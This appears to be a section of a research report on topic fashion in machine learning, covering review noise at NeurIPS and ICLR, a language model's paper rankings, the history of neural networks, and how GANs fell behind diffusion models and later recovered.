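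Reviewers' scores for a paper became less spread out after the discussion, but the average hardly changed in either group. Reviewers who opened the discussion with low scores raised them a little, and those who opened with high scores lowered them, so the others influenced the first speaker as well as the other way round. Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on reviews of medical care, in which discussion made the two members of a pair agree more but didn't bring different pairs any closer together.

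The trial provides strong evidence against one kind of herding, but little evidence about topic fashion. Every reviewer had written a review before the discussion opened, so any preference for fashionable subjects would have affected the initial scores. Randomly assigning the speaking order couldn't change those scores.

### Two committees for the same paper

Any effect of topic on acceptance operates within a very noisy review process. NeurIPS has measured this noise twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

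These figures make the committees look more consistent than they were, because two committees that both reject most papers will usually agree. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. Had they chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They disagreed only about a third less often than that. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees agreed least on the most prestigious selections. One picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

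Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs involved to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, they said that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way, so those disagreements may have been harmless. Some of the others arose because one committee found a flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Some authors also replied carefully only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which could have made the two committees disagree more than they otherwise would have.

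Reviewing at ICLR is probably about as noisy as at NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ICLR review records to simulate two committees, and with three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement for 2021 matches the 23.0% at NeurIPS. In a similar simulation, Tran and colleagues found that the noise varies by topic. An accepted ICLR 2020 paper would have been accepted again 66% of the time overall, 59% if it was about computer vision, and 68% if it was about theory.

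Reviewers' scores are also poor predictors of which accepted papers will become influential. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared scores with citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones, although a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high.

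Tran and colleagues found the same at ICLR. The rank correlation between review scores and citation rate was 0.46 across all 2020 submissions, but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected papers. They conclude that much of the overall correlation comes from the attention that acceptance itself brings.

Consistent bias can be a worse fault in a review process than noise. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists, and that random errors at least prevent a conference from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. A paper on an unfashionable subject that is rejected by bad luck can be accepted at the next conference, unless reviewers everywhere dislike the subject.

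A recognition-based reward that used thousands of acceptance decisions would average out luck but not the small preferences that reviewers share. An eight-point gap between new and old topics is hard to see in twenty papers but clear in several thousand.

### When a language model chooses the papers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, asked how a conference would look if an AI system selected the papers. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, pairs of papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and asked which was better, three million times in all. They then gave each paper a strength, β, so that the chance of paper i beating paper j was

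1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

Two equally strong papers each have a 50% chance of winning, and a paper one unit stronger than its opponent has a 73% chance. Zhang and colleagues chose the strengths that best fitted the results, ranked the 7,158 papers by strength and accepted the same number from the top as ICLR had.

The papers the model chose averaged 20.00 citations, about the same as the 19.36 for those the human reviewers chose and well above the 8.56 for papers picked at random. But only 41% of the papers that ICLR accepted were also on the model's list, somewhat less than the overlap between two NeurIPS committees. The disagreement followed a clear pattern by subject.

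| Area, ICLR 2024 | Accepted by human reviewers | Accepted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Optimization | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Robotics and autonomy | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Societal considerations | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Human reviewers accepted half of the papers on learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, so they hardly penalized the subject for having little immediate use. The model accepted about one in eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may prefer practical work because the web text it learned from contains so much of it, or that it may have been unable to follow the mathematics. Newer models may understand it better. The tested model's preference for papers on societal considerations would probably help at least some work on AI safety.

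These preferences barely raised the average citations of the papers the model chose. When Zhang and colleagues made it accept the same share of papers from each area as the human reviewers had, its choices still averaged 18.97 citations. Nearly all of its citation gain came from how it ranked papers within areas, and its large shift away from theory added at most about one citation per paper.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each abstract was, in meaning, from the most similar abstract at the same conference. At every conference they examined, the papers that the model placed in the top tiers had closer matches than those that people placed there. A close match means that somebody else submitted something similar in the same year, so the result is consistent with the model favouring crowded subjects. It could also arise because the model favours particular areas, if papers in those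 areas happen to be more alike. A system rewarded by such a judge would have little reason to work on a problem that nobody else had taken up.

Language models already influence decisions at ICLR. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 26.65% of reviews in the latest edition they studied contained a substantial amount of AI-assisted text. Within the same research area, these reviews scored human-written papers about 0.25 points higher than other reviews did. That difference is nearly a third of the gap between chain-of-thought and activation functions in the score at which a paper has an even chance of acceptance. If reviewers use language models much more for some topics than for others, acceptance rates could shift between topics even if the papers stayed the same.

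## Neural networks, from the perceptron controversy to deep learning

A research subject can stay out of favour for decades, and neural networks are the best-known example in AI. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. It learns by changing its weights when it gives a wrong answer, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Nearly all leading AI systems now use neural networks, but for much of the time between the mid-1960s and 2012 most AI researchers worked on something else.

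### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron to the press in 1958 with the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work. The first machine, the Mark 1, had 400 inputs wired to 512 intermediate units, which fed eight output units. Each output unit multiplied its incoming signals by their weights, added up the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. Only these weights could change. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could do a task, his learning rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

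In an early simulation, the perceptron correctly said whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported Rosenblatt's prediction that later versions would recognise people and, after one more difficult step, translate speech. But as Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the task was easier than it looked, because the perceptron judged shapes to be similar if they overlapped in its field of view. It couldn't have told squares from triangles of the same size if both could appear on either side.

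Rosenblatt knew about these weaknesses. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, and he was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising relationships such as one object being inside another.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Around 1963, he and the mathematician Seymour Papert began studying what perceptrons could not do, and they published this work in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

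The simplest example is exclusive-or, in which a unit with two inputs must switch on when exactly one input is on and stay off otherwise. The unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ.

- With neither input on, the total is 0. The unit must stay off, so θ can't be negative.
- With one input on, the unit must switch on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ.
- With both on, the total is w₁ + w₂, which is more than 2θ and therefore more than θ. The unit switches on when it should stay off.

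No choice of weights works, so no amount of training can help.

Minsky and Papert proved similar results for perceptrons with intermediate units, on the condition that each unit received input from only a small part of the picture. One task was to decide whether the marked points in a picture form a connected figure. They drew four long figures that differed only at their ends. Changing either end of the first figure joined its pieces, but changing both ends left it in pieces again. If no unit receives input from both ends, each change adds a fixed amount to the perceptron's total. Since either change alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together must pass it too, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Another task, deciding whether the number of marked points is odd or even, requires at least one unit that receives input from the whole picture.

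These proofs apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves exclusive-or. In one such network, both inputs have a weight of 1, the output unit has a threshold of 0.5, and a hidden unit that switches on only when both inputs are on sends the output −2. With one input on, the total is 1 and the output switches on, but with both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off. Researchers already knew this in 1961, but they had no effective method for training the weights of several layers.

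Minsky and Papert discussed larger networks only briefly. They gave an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters needed to justify their approach and its share of the funding.

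David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that the simple perceptron was only a first step, and that people can't see at a glance whether a complicated figure is connected either. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival project, later said that his group had already moved on to more sophisticated networks than those in the book. Minsky rejected the idea that later networks had escaped the limits, calling it a "false rumor" in a recorded interview.

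### Money and the first decline

*Perceptrons* can't have started the decline, because many researchers had already left the field. A group at the Stanford Research Institute moved from neural networks to robotics in 1966, when its funding ran out. By then Widrow was applying his learning method to antennas and telephone systems. Both groups had struggled to train networks with several layers. They weren't in an information cascade, because they were acting on their own results. People who had never worked on neural networks and relied on what they had heard about the book were much closer to being in one, although Minsky's arguments had been circulating since about 1960.

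Funding is the best-documented form of withheld recognition, but the evidence is mostly oral. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer Rosenblatt roughly $40,000 to $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give other projects hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA's money for AI went to the symbolic approach. At a memorial event after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, a senior colleague said that Rosenblatt had enjoyed hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the money "melted like summer snow". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Rosenblatt had other large grants, which is possible because he also worked on other subjects.

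Unpopularity was only one reason the money was lost. The growth of American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required research to have a direct military use. Rosenblatt's colleague blamed the amendment. Denicoff also thought Rosenblatt wasn't offering a large practical benefit.

The rivals did compete for the same resources, however. Papert (1988), who admits he is not a neutral observer, wrote that some hostility lay behind the book, and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. Recollections from after neural networks recovered are less reliable. In 1969 Minsky and Papert estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. In an interview with Olazaran about twenty years later, Minsky put the number of neural network projects in the early 1960s at "maybe thousands",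 which makes the later collapse look more dramatic.

Olazaran concludes that rhetoric, allies and institutions settled the controversy, and that the evidence did not favor the case against neural networks. But he starts from a theory in which evidence alone can never settle a scientific dispute, so he would probably have described any dispute this way. His account of researchers who couldn't train their networks suggests that the loss of confidence was partly reasonable. The weakest step in the case against neural networks was the inference that the limits of single-layer networks also applied to multilayer ones, for which Minsky and Papert had offered only an opinion.

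Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States, among others, continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s. Much of this work moved from AI to neuroscience and psychology, where it had a different audience. A subject that researchers neglect in one field can therefore survive in another.

### Backpropagation and the second decline

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a practical way to train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the error in the network's output, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed to it, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Rosenblatt's units couldn't be trained this way because they were either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect on the answer. Units with a smooth response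 solve this problem. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it attracted little attention.

Neural networks became popular again, then lost ground in the 1990s to other methods, especially support vector machines, which researchers had good technical reasons to prefer. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the widest possible gap between them. Its training has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find, whereas a neural network can settle on a poor one. Support vector machines also worked well on the small datasets of the time.

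Conference reviewers may have shared this preference, according to one early report. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt, then at Microsoft, wrote in 2003 that the organisers of NeurIPS had pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and those on support vector machines were more likely. They gave no figures, and were themselves arguing for a type of neural network. The pattern doesn't show bias by itself, since the neural network papers may have been weaker.

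Pioneers of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, have since told stories of unfair rejections in this period. Some are probably true, but the stories come from people who turned out to be right, and they include no comparison with rejected papers on other subjects.

Topic counts suggest that neural networks were hardly an abandoned subject in the later years. Glauner, Du and colleagues (2017), in *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited*, extracted key phrases from 53,526 abstracts published between 2007 and mid-2016. Over the whole period, "neural network" ranked second, behind "support vector machine". The counts don't show the low point, however, because the revival had begun in about 2006. They also give more weight to phrases from highly cited journals and conferences, so they measure prestige as well as the number of papers.

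### Waiting for data and hardware

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, AlexNet, in a competition to identify the contents of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. With five guesses allowed per picture, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. The organisers kept the test answers secret, so neither a method's popularity nor reviewers' taste could affect the score. Few other episodes in the history of AI have such a clear measure of quality that is separate from recognition.

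AlexNet was a larger version of a design from the late 1980s with some newer refinements. It was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once and were developed mainly for video games. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. On this view, a lack of suitable hardware and software held neural networks back for decades, and doubters were right that the method didn't yet work well, even if they were wrong about why.

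Terrence Sejnowski, a neural network researcher, estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen about tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, a calculation cost around 2,500 times less in 1986, when backpropagation became popular, than in 1969, when *Perceptrons* appeared. If the trend continued, the cost would have fallen by another factor of roughly 160,000 by 2012.

Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped. He told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless because the means to build it well did not exist. A reader commenting on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that early computers saved silicon by reusing one small circuit, while a network built in hardware would have needed a great many circuits working at once.

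Limited hardware explains why researchers failed to build large neural networks better than it explains why they lost interest in the idea. Theory and small experiments needed little computing power, and the method that Werbos described in 1974 could have been tested on toy problems such as exclusive-or. According to Olazaran, symbolic AI researchers at ARPA-funded centres had a monopoly on computing resources in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The poor tools available for neural networks were therefore partly a result of their unpopularity, as well as a cause of it.

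For these reasons it was probably reasonable to neglect neural networks as unlikely to work soon, but less reasonable to conclude that they could never work. Graphics processors came from outside the field but, like the pandemic, they made a subject more useful as well as more popular.

### Researchers who kept their topics

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied what happened to researchers already working in machine learning when deep learning became dominant. They followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and recorded their papers at the two conferences up to 2022.

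To measure how closely scientists stuck to their earlier work, they used a computer to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts, much as the study of ICLR topics did. For each year, they compared a scientist's new papers with all of that scientist's previous ones, giving a persistence score from 0 to 100. The average was about 41. Comparing a few papers with many can distort the score, so they drew samples of equal size 1,000 times and averaged the results. They then compared the scores with the papers' citation rank among all papers from the same conference and year, adjusting for the scientist's collaborators, previous results and fixed personal characteristics.

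Before 2013, persistence made no clear difference to citations. From 2013 on, a persistence score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. This gap was near zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew to about 2.8 percentile points by 2022. As a compensating benefit, more persistent scientists published about 0.28 more papers a year for each ten points.

A persistent scientist could incur a penalty just because their subject was becoming less popular. Bao and colleagues tested this by sorting the papers into 30 topics and ranking each paper only against others on the same topic in the same year. The penalty fell from 1.54 to 1.24 points, so topic popularity seems to account for about a fifth of it.

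That estimate is uncertain. Adjusting for whether a scientist's topics were growing, in a second test, hardly changed the penalty, and adjusting for each scientist's main topic, in a third, raised it slightly. On the other hand, 30 topics are very few for two decades of machine learning. A topic that broad could contain both a fashionable method and an unfashionable one, and any advantage one had over the other would be part of the remaining four-fifths of the penalty. That part could also reflect better work by scientists who changed direction. Bao and colleagues say they can't separate reviewers' preferences from real differences in quality.

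The study doesn't show that changing subject caused higher citations, either. Among 926 pairs of scientists matched for similar careers before 2013, the more persistent member had a citation rank only about one point lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample also shrank from 1,398 scientists in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left had generally published less and been cited less, and returning them to the sample at their earlier level made the penalty for persistence slightly larger. But the penalty covers only papers that the conferences accepted, because a scientist whose papers on an old subject were all rejected would have no citation rank for that year.

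Persistence here means resemblance to one's own earlier work, whatever the subject, so someone who had worked on neural networks since 2003 and kept doing so would score highly. Scientists whose earlier papers were already close to deep learning published about 0.16 more papers a year after 2013. Persistence seems to have been a disadvantage mainly for people who had kept working on other subjects.

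Scientists who had published more changed direction less. Each additional paper in one year was associated with a persistence score about three points higher the next year. This could reflect stubbornness or a sensible reluctance to give up a productive line of work.

### What one success can't show

Neural networks are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how neglected subjects usually turn out. In the 1960s Rosenblatt also ran experiments on whether memories could be transferred between rats. Interest collapsed after other laboratories failed to reproduce the early results, and the subject has had no comparable revival. Analog computers, which represent numbers as continuously varying voltages, fell out of favour at about the same time as the perceptron, and digital machines still dominate.

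Funders see many more failures than historians of successful ideas do. Denicoff recalled how often researchers told him they needed just one more year and another million dollars. Rosenblatt's supporters would have said much the same, and nothing they said in 1969 would have clearly distinguished them from people whose projects never worked. Finding out how often neglect is a mistake would require listing the subjects that were unpopular at a given date and following all of them, including the forgotten ones.

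The history of neural networks shows that a whole field can undervalue an idea for decades. A reward based on recognition would have drawn an AI researcher to deep learning after 2013, when it was popular and productive. In 1975 it would have given the researcher little reason to try to train networks with several layers, the problem whose solution later made the subject useful. This doesn't prove that the researcher should have tried, because whether a neglected problem is worth working on also depends on its importance and the chance of progress.

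### A narrower field after 2012

The success of deep learning made the main machine learning conferences more alike. ICLR began in 2013 as a conference devoted to deep learning. Bao and colleagues took the most distinctive words from each ICLR abstract and counted how often they appeared at ICML and NeurIPS in the same year. The differences between the conferences shrank over the following decade. Reviewers may have become more receptive to deep learning, or authors may have sent the same kinds of paper to all three. Either way, a researcher on an unfashionable subject now has less chance of finding a major conference with a different focus.

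*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) analysed the topics of AI papers on a large preprint website and found that their diversity had stopped increasing in recent years. Research involving private companies covered a narrower range of topics than university research and was more influential, measured partly by citations. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and did less work on other AI methods, the social and ethical implications of AI, and applications such as health.

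Stagnation isn't the same as decline, and some concentration is to be expected when one method works much better than its rivals. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the move to large language models narrowed the field further. ICLR acceptance data suggest a strong pull toward language models, since several of the conference's fastest-growing topics in 2026 were about them, such as masked diffusion language models and language-model agents. But many other topics may have grown too, so only a measure of diversity across the whole field could settle whether it narrowed.

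If companies' influence does steer the field, computing power may again determine which ideas get a fair test. Researchers now have excellent hardware and software for training large neural networks, but much less for methods that work differently. Results from those methods will tend to look poor, as results from neural networks once did, whatever the methods' merits. Popular methods within deep learning may not last either. Generative adversarial networks, once a popular way to produce images, later lost their lead.

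## Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are neural networks that learn to produce new examples, usually images, resembling the ones they were trained on. They became one of the most popular subjects in deep learning within a few years of their invention in 2014, but diffusion models overtook them after 2021. Researchers can score the images that different GANs produce, which gives a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations or reviewers.

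### Two networks trained against each other

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. Another, the discriminator, looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real collection and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, since each has to improve because the other does. Both networks learn from a single formula:

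min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

- x is a real image, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is real.
- z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, and D(G(z)) is the discriminator's estimate for that image.
- E means an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second.
- max_D and min_G mean that training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

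If the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, V is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1), or about −0.21. If the generated images improve until the discriminator can only guess, it gives every image 0.5 and V falls to about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator cannot lower V further against the best possible discriminator, and that it reaches this minimum only by reproducing the distribution of real images exactly.

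The proof assumes that training can change the distribution of generated images directly. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the result doesn't apply to real training, which changes a network's weights instead. In practice GANs were unstable, and the generator could collapse and turn many different random inputs into the same image. Early in training, the discriminator also rejects the generator's poor images so confidently that the generator learns almost nothing from the original objective. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. When D(G(z)) is 0.01, this gives a learning signal 99 times as strong.

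The first results were good but not decisive. On a rough measure of how well each model fitted unseen data, the GAN beat three other models on handwritten digits and came second on faces. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that their images were competitive with those of existing methods and showed the method's potential.

### From two papers to several hundred

Researchers soon published modified versions of GANs, usually with names ending in GAN. An online list, *the gan zoo*, started as a fun attempt to compile them all. Faria and Carneiro (2020), in *Why are generative adversarial networks so fascinating and annoying?*, plotted its growth from 2 papers in June 2014 to 502 in September 2018. Holger Caesar stopped adding papers to a similar list, *really-awesome-gan*, in November 2017, explaining that GANs had gone from an exotic topic to the mainstream.

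For later years, *3D GANs and Latent Space* (2023) gives Google Scholar result counts, which include a lot of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2014, so nearly all of that year's 6,760 results must concern something else, perhaps gallium nitride, a semiconductor written GaN. The last column subtracts the 2014 figure from each later year's count (and half of it from the half-year's), assuming the noise stayed constant.

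| Year | Google Scholar results | Results above the 2014 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 6,760 | – |
| 2015 | 7,080 | 320 |
| 2016 | 8,340 | 1,580 |
| 2017 | 10,700 | 3,940 |
| 2018 | 17,500 | 10,740 |
| 2019 | 29,500 | 22,740 |
| 2020 | 41,900 | 35,140 |
| 2021 | 40,500 | 33,740 |
| 2022 (to June) | 23,300 | 19,920 |

The results levelled off in 2021 but had not clearly fallen by mid-2022. The change was more visible at the leading conferences. *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) mapped papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2024 by the similarity of their abstracts, and found that GANs went out of fashion as diffusion models came in. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), major AI conferences had almost no papers on diffusion models before 2021, but had about 128 in 2022, 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025.

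Researchers who used GANs as a tool moved away from them later. One common use is to generate extra examples of rare cases, such as an uncommon disease, so that another program has enough to learn from. *Rebalancing the Scales* (2025), a review of this work, counted 8 papers in 2020, 22 in 2021, 42 in 2023 and 12 in 2024. Applied work on GANs thus peaked two years after diffusion models began to grow.

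### Seven variants with equal tuning

By 2017 practitioners had many GAN variants to choose from but no reliable way to compare them, because a GAN's results depend heavily on settings, such as how fast it learns, that researchers choose by trial and error.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and that with randomly chosen settings, each method's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, where lower is better. The best of 10 attempts will score about 45 on average, and the best of 100 about 35. A team that tries 100 settings for its own method and 10 for a rival will report an improvement of about ten points that doesn't exist, even if nobody cheats.

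Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, removed this advantage. They compared seven GANs that differed mainly in their training formulas, along with a variational autoencoder, a different kind of image generator. All the models had the same or similar network designs. They tried 100 random settings for each model on each of four image collections, then retrained the best version of each 50 times from different random starting points. Repeating the study would take one graphics processor almost seven years.

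Their main score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An existing image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the score compares the lists for real and generated pictures. If each list held a single number, the formula would be

FID = (μ_real − μ_generated)² + (σ_real − σ_generated)²

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. The full version does the same for long lists and also allows for correlations between the numbers. A score of 0 means that the two sets match. Images that all look alike have too little spread, so the score gets worse if a generator collapses. It can't detect copying, however, and a generator that had memorised its training images would score perfectly.

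The table shows the average scores of the retrained models. Lower is better.

| Model | Main feature | Digits | Clothing | Small photos | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN | Original formula | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| NS GAN | Original, with the stronger learning signal | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | Squared errors | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | Discriminator gives a score, not a probability | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
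| WGAN GP | WGAN with a penalty on steep changes in score | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | NS GAN with a similar penalty near real images | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | Discriminator that reconstructs images | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | Not a GAN | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

No GAN scored best on every dataset, and WGAN GP had the best score on faces but the worst on digits. Lucic and colleagues conclude that most of the models can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a bad model can beat a good one if it is tuned much more. They found no evidence that any variant consistently outperformed NS GAN, which dates from the 2014 paper.

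The table supports the last claim less firmly than the others. WGAN had a better average than NS GAN on all four collections. The gap was negligible on digits and small on photos, but on clothing and faces it was at least three times the usual variation between training runs. So training formulas mattered somewhat, but much less consistently than one would expect from the several hundred named variants in the literature.

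Lucic and colleagues also built a test with a clearer standard of success. The models had to draw triangles, so a computer could check how many of the drawings were close to true triangles (precision) and how many unseen triangles the model could reproduce (recall). Many models struggled even with this simple task, but NS GAN and WGAN did well on both measures.

### Credit for small changes

The study shows that a paper could report a better GAN when much of the improvement came from tuning. Reviewers would have had trouble noticing, because a table of best scores looks the same whether the gain came from a better model or from tuning. An automatic judge that reads only titles and abstracts, like the citation predictor Hoepner and colleagues trained, would do no better.

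There is weaker evidence on how much recognition the small changes earned. Lucic and colleagues picked variants that were already well known, and the list of 502 doesn't record which papers a conference accepted. Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) write that popular topics often lead to higher acceptance rates, but they don't measure this. The map of ICLR papers showed no systematic differences between subfields in scores or acceptance. Judging a map by eye could miss differences as small as those Xu and colleagues found, but a large advantage for GAN papers would probably have been visible.

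Citations clearly favoured GAN research. Eger and colleagues ranked about 12,400 machine learning papers from June 2017 to December 2018 by their citations relative to other papers posted within ten days of them. A GAN paper came first, and GANs and other adversarial methods were prominent in the top 100. The inventors of GANs gained most. A journal version of their 2014 paper, published in 2020, had 20,068 citations by the end of 2022, more than any other article covered by *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024).

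Those two papers were more than small variations, however. The one Eger and colleagues ranked first generated photographs of invented celebrities by training on small images and gradually increasing their size. Faria and Carneiro describe how generated faces grew from 32 × 32 pixels in 2014 to 1024 × 1024 in 2018. This progress came largely from better network designs. Lucic and colleagues kept the design fixed, so their study couldn't detect it. Their result applies to the many new training formulas, not to all the field's work.

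### Other crowded subjects

Researchers have found the same problem elsewhere in machine learning. By the late 2010s, neural networks dominated the literature on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and new methods were regularly presented as substantial progress. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, re-examined methods published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce 12 of them, and simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, could beat 11 of those. This result is worse than the one for GANs, whose variants at least matched the original.

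Two checks followed in 2020. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* examined methods that teach a program which images are alike, and found that most of the claimed gains disappeared in fair comparisons. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* examined methods that shrink networks by removing weights, and found that researchers had tested them in such different ways that nobody could tell how much progress the field had made.

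In all these subjects, the new methods were easy to propose, and authors usually ran the comparisons themselves. A rush into a subject brought weak methods, as it did in the first COVID-19 papers, though GAN researchers were not responding to an emergency. Prestige gave little protection against these weaknesses.

Reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, which rewards a model for correct answers, now looks similar. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which tracks topics in AI papers, reports that two terms from this work, GRPO (a training algorithm) and RLVR (training on answers that a computer can check), rose while older methods based on people's preferences declined. This shows that researchers are moving to these methods, but not whether the newer variants are better than the earlier ones. To find out, researchers would have to follow Lucic and colleagues in giving every variant the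 same starting model and the same number of tuning attempts, and in reporting the spread of scores as well as the best one.

### Diffusion models and a revival in 2025

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol published "Diffusion models beat GANs on image synthesis". On small images of a thousand kinds of object, their model had an FID of 2.91, compared with 4.06 for a leading GAN. It needed 250 passes through the network for each image, whereas a GAN needs one.

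The switch to diffusion models therefore had a measurable reason, but GANs' reputation may have made it larger. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that a reputation for unstable training did lasting damage to GAN research. The networks inside leading GANs still resembled a design from 2015, while diffusion researchers had adopted newer ones. GANs looked worse partly because of these older designs.

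Huang and colleagues fixed the instability first. In their training formula, the discriminator judges each generated image relative to a real one, which discourages collapse. The formula also penalises the discriminator if its score changes steeply around real or generated images. They tested these components on pictures made of three handwritten digits. With all the components, the generator produced all 1,000 possible combinations. Without the relative judgement it produced 693, and when the penalty applied only around real images, training failed. They then replaced the old network design and called the result R3GAN.

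| Image collection | R3GAN | Earlier GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 pixels | 1.95 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| Objects, 64 × 64 pixels | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 |

The warning from 2017 applies to these FID scores. Huang and colleagues tuned their final model and compared it mostly with scores that other teams had published. In a more controlled test on the larger face images, they kept the training length and network size about the same and mostly reused the earlier GAN's settings. The score then improved by only about 6%, from 7.52 to 7.05, compared with 27% in the table.

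R3GAN's images were also slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on large images of many kinds of object or on generating images from text, the task that made diffusion models famous. The results show that researchers gave up on GANs for small images too early, but they don't show that GANs could compete with the leading image generators.

GANs have since found smaller uses. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies R3GAN to embryo images, where few examples are available. Researchers have also combined adversarial training with diffusion models, the rival method. The *‘GAN’ directory*, an online reading list, includes several such papers from 2023, among them UFOGen, which makes an image in a single pass.

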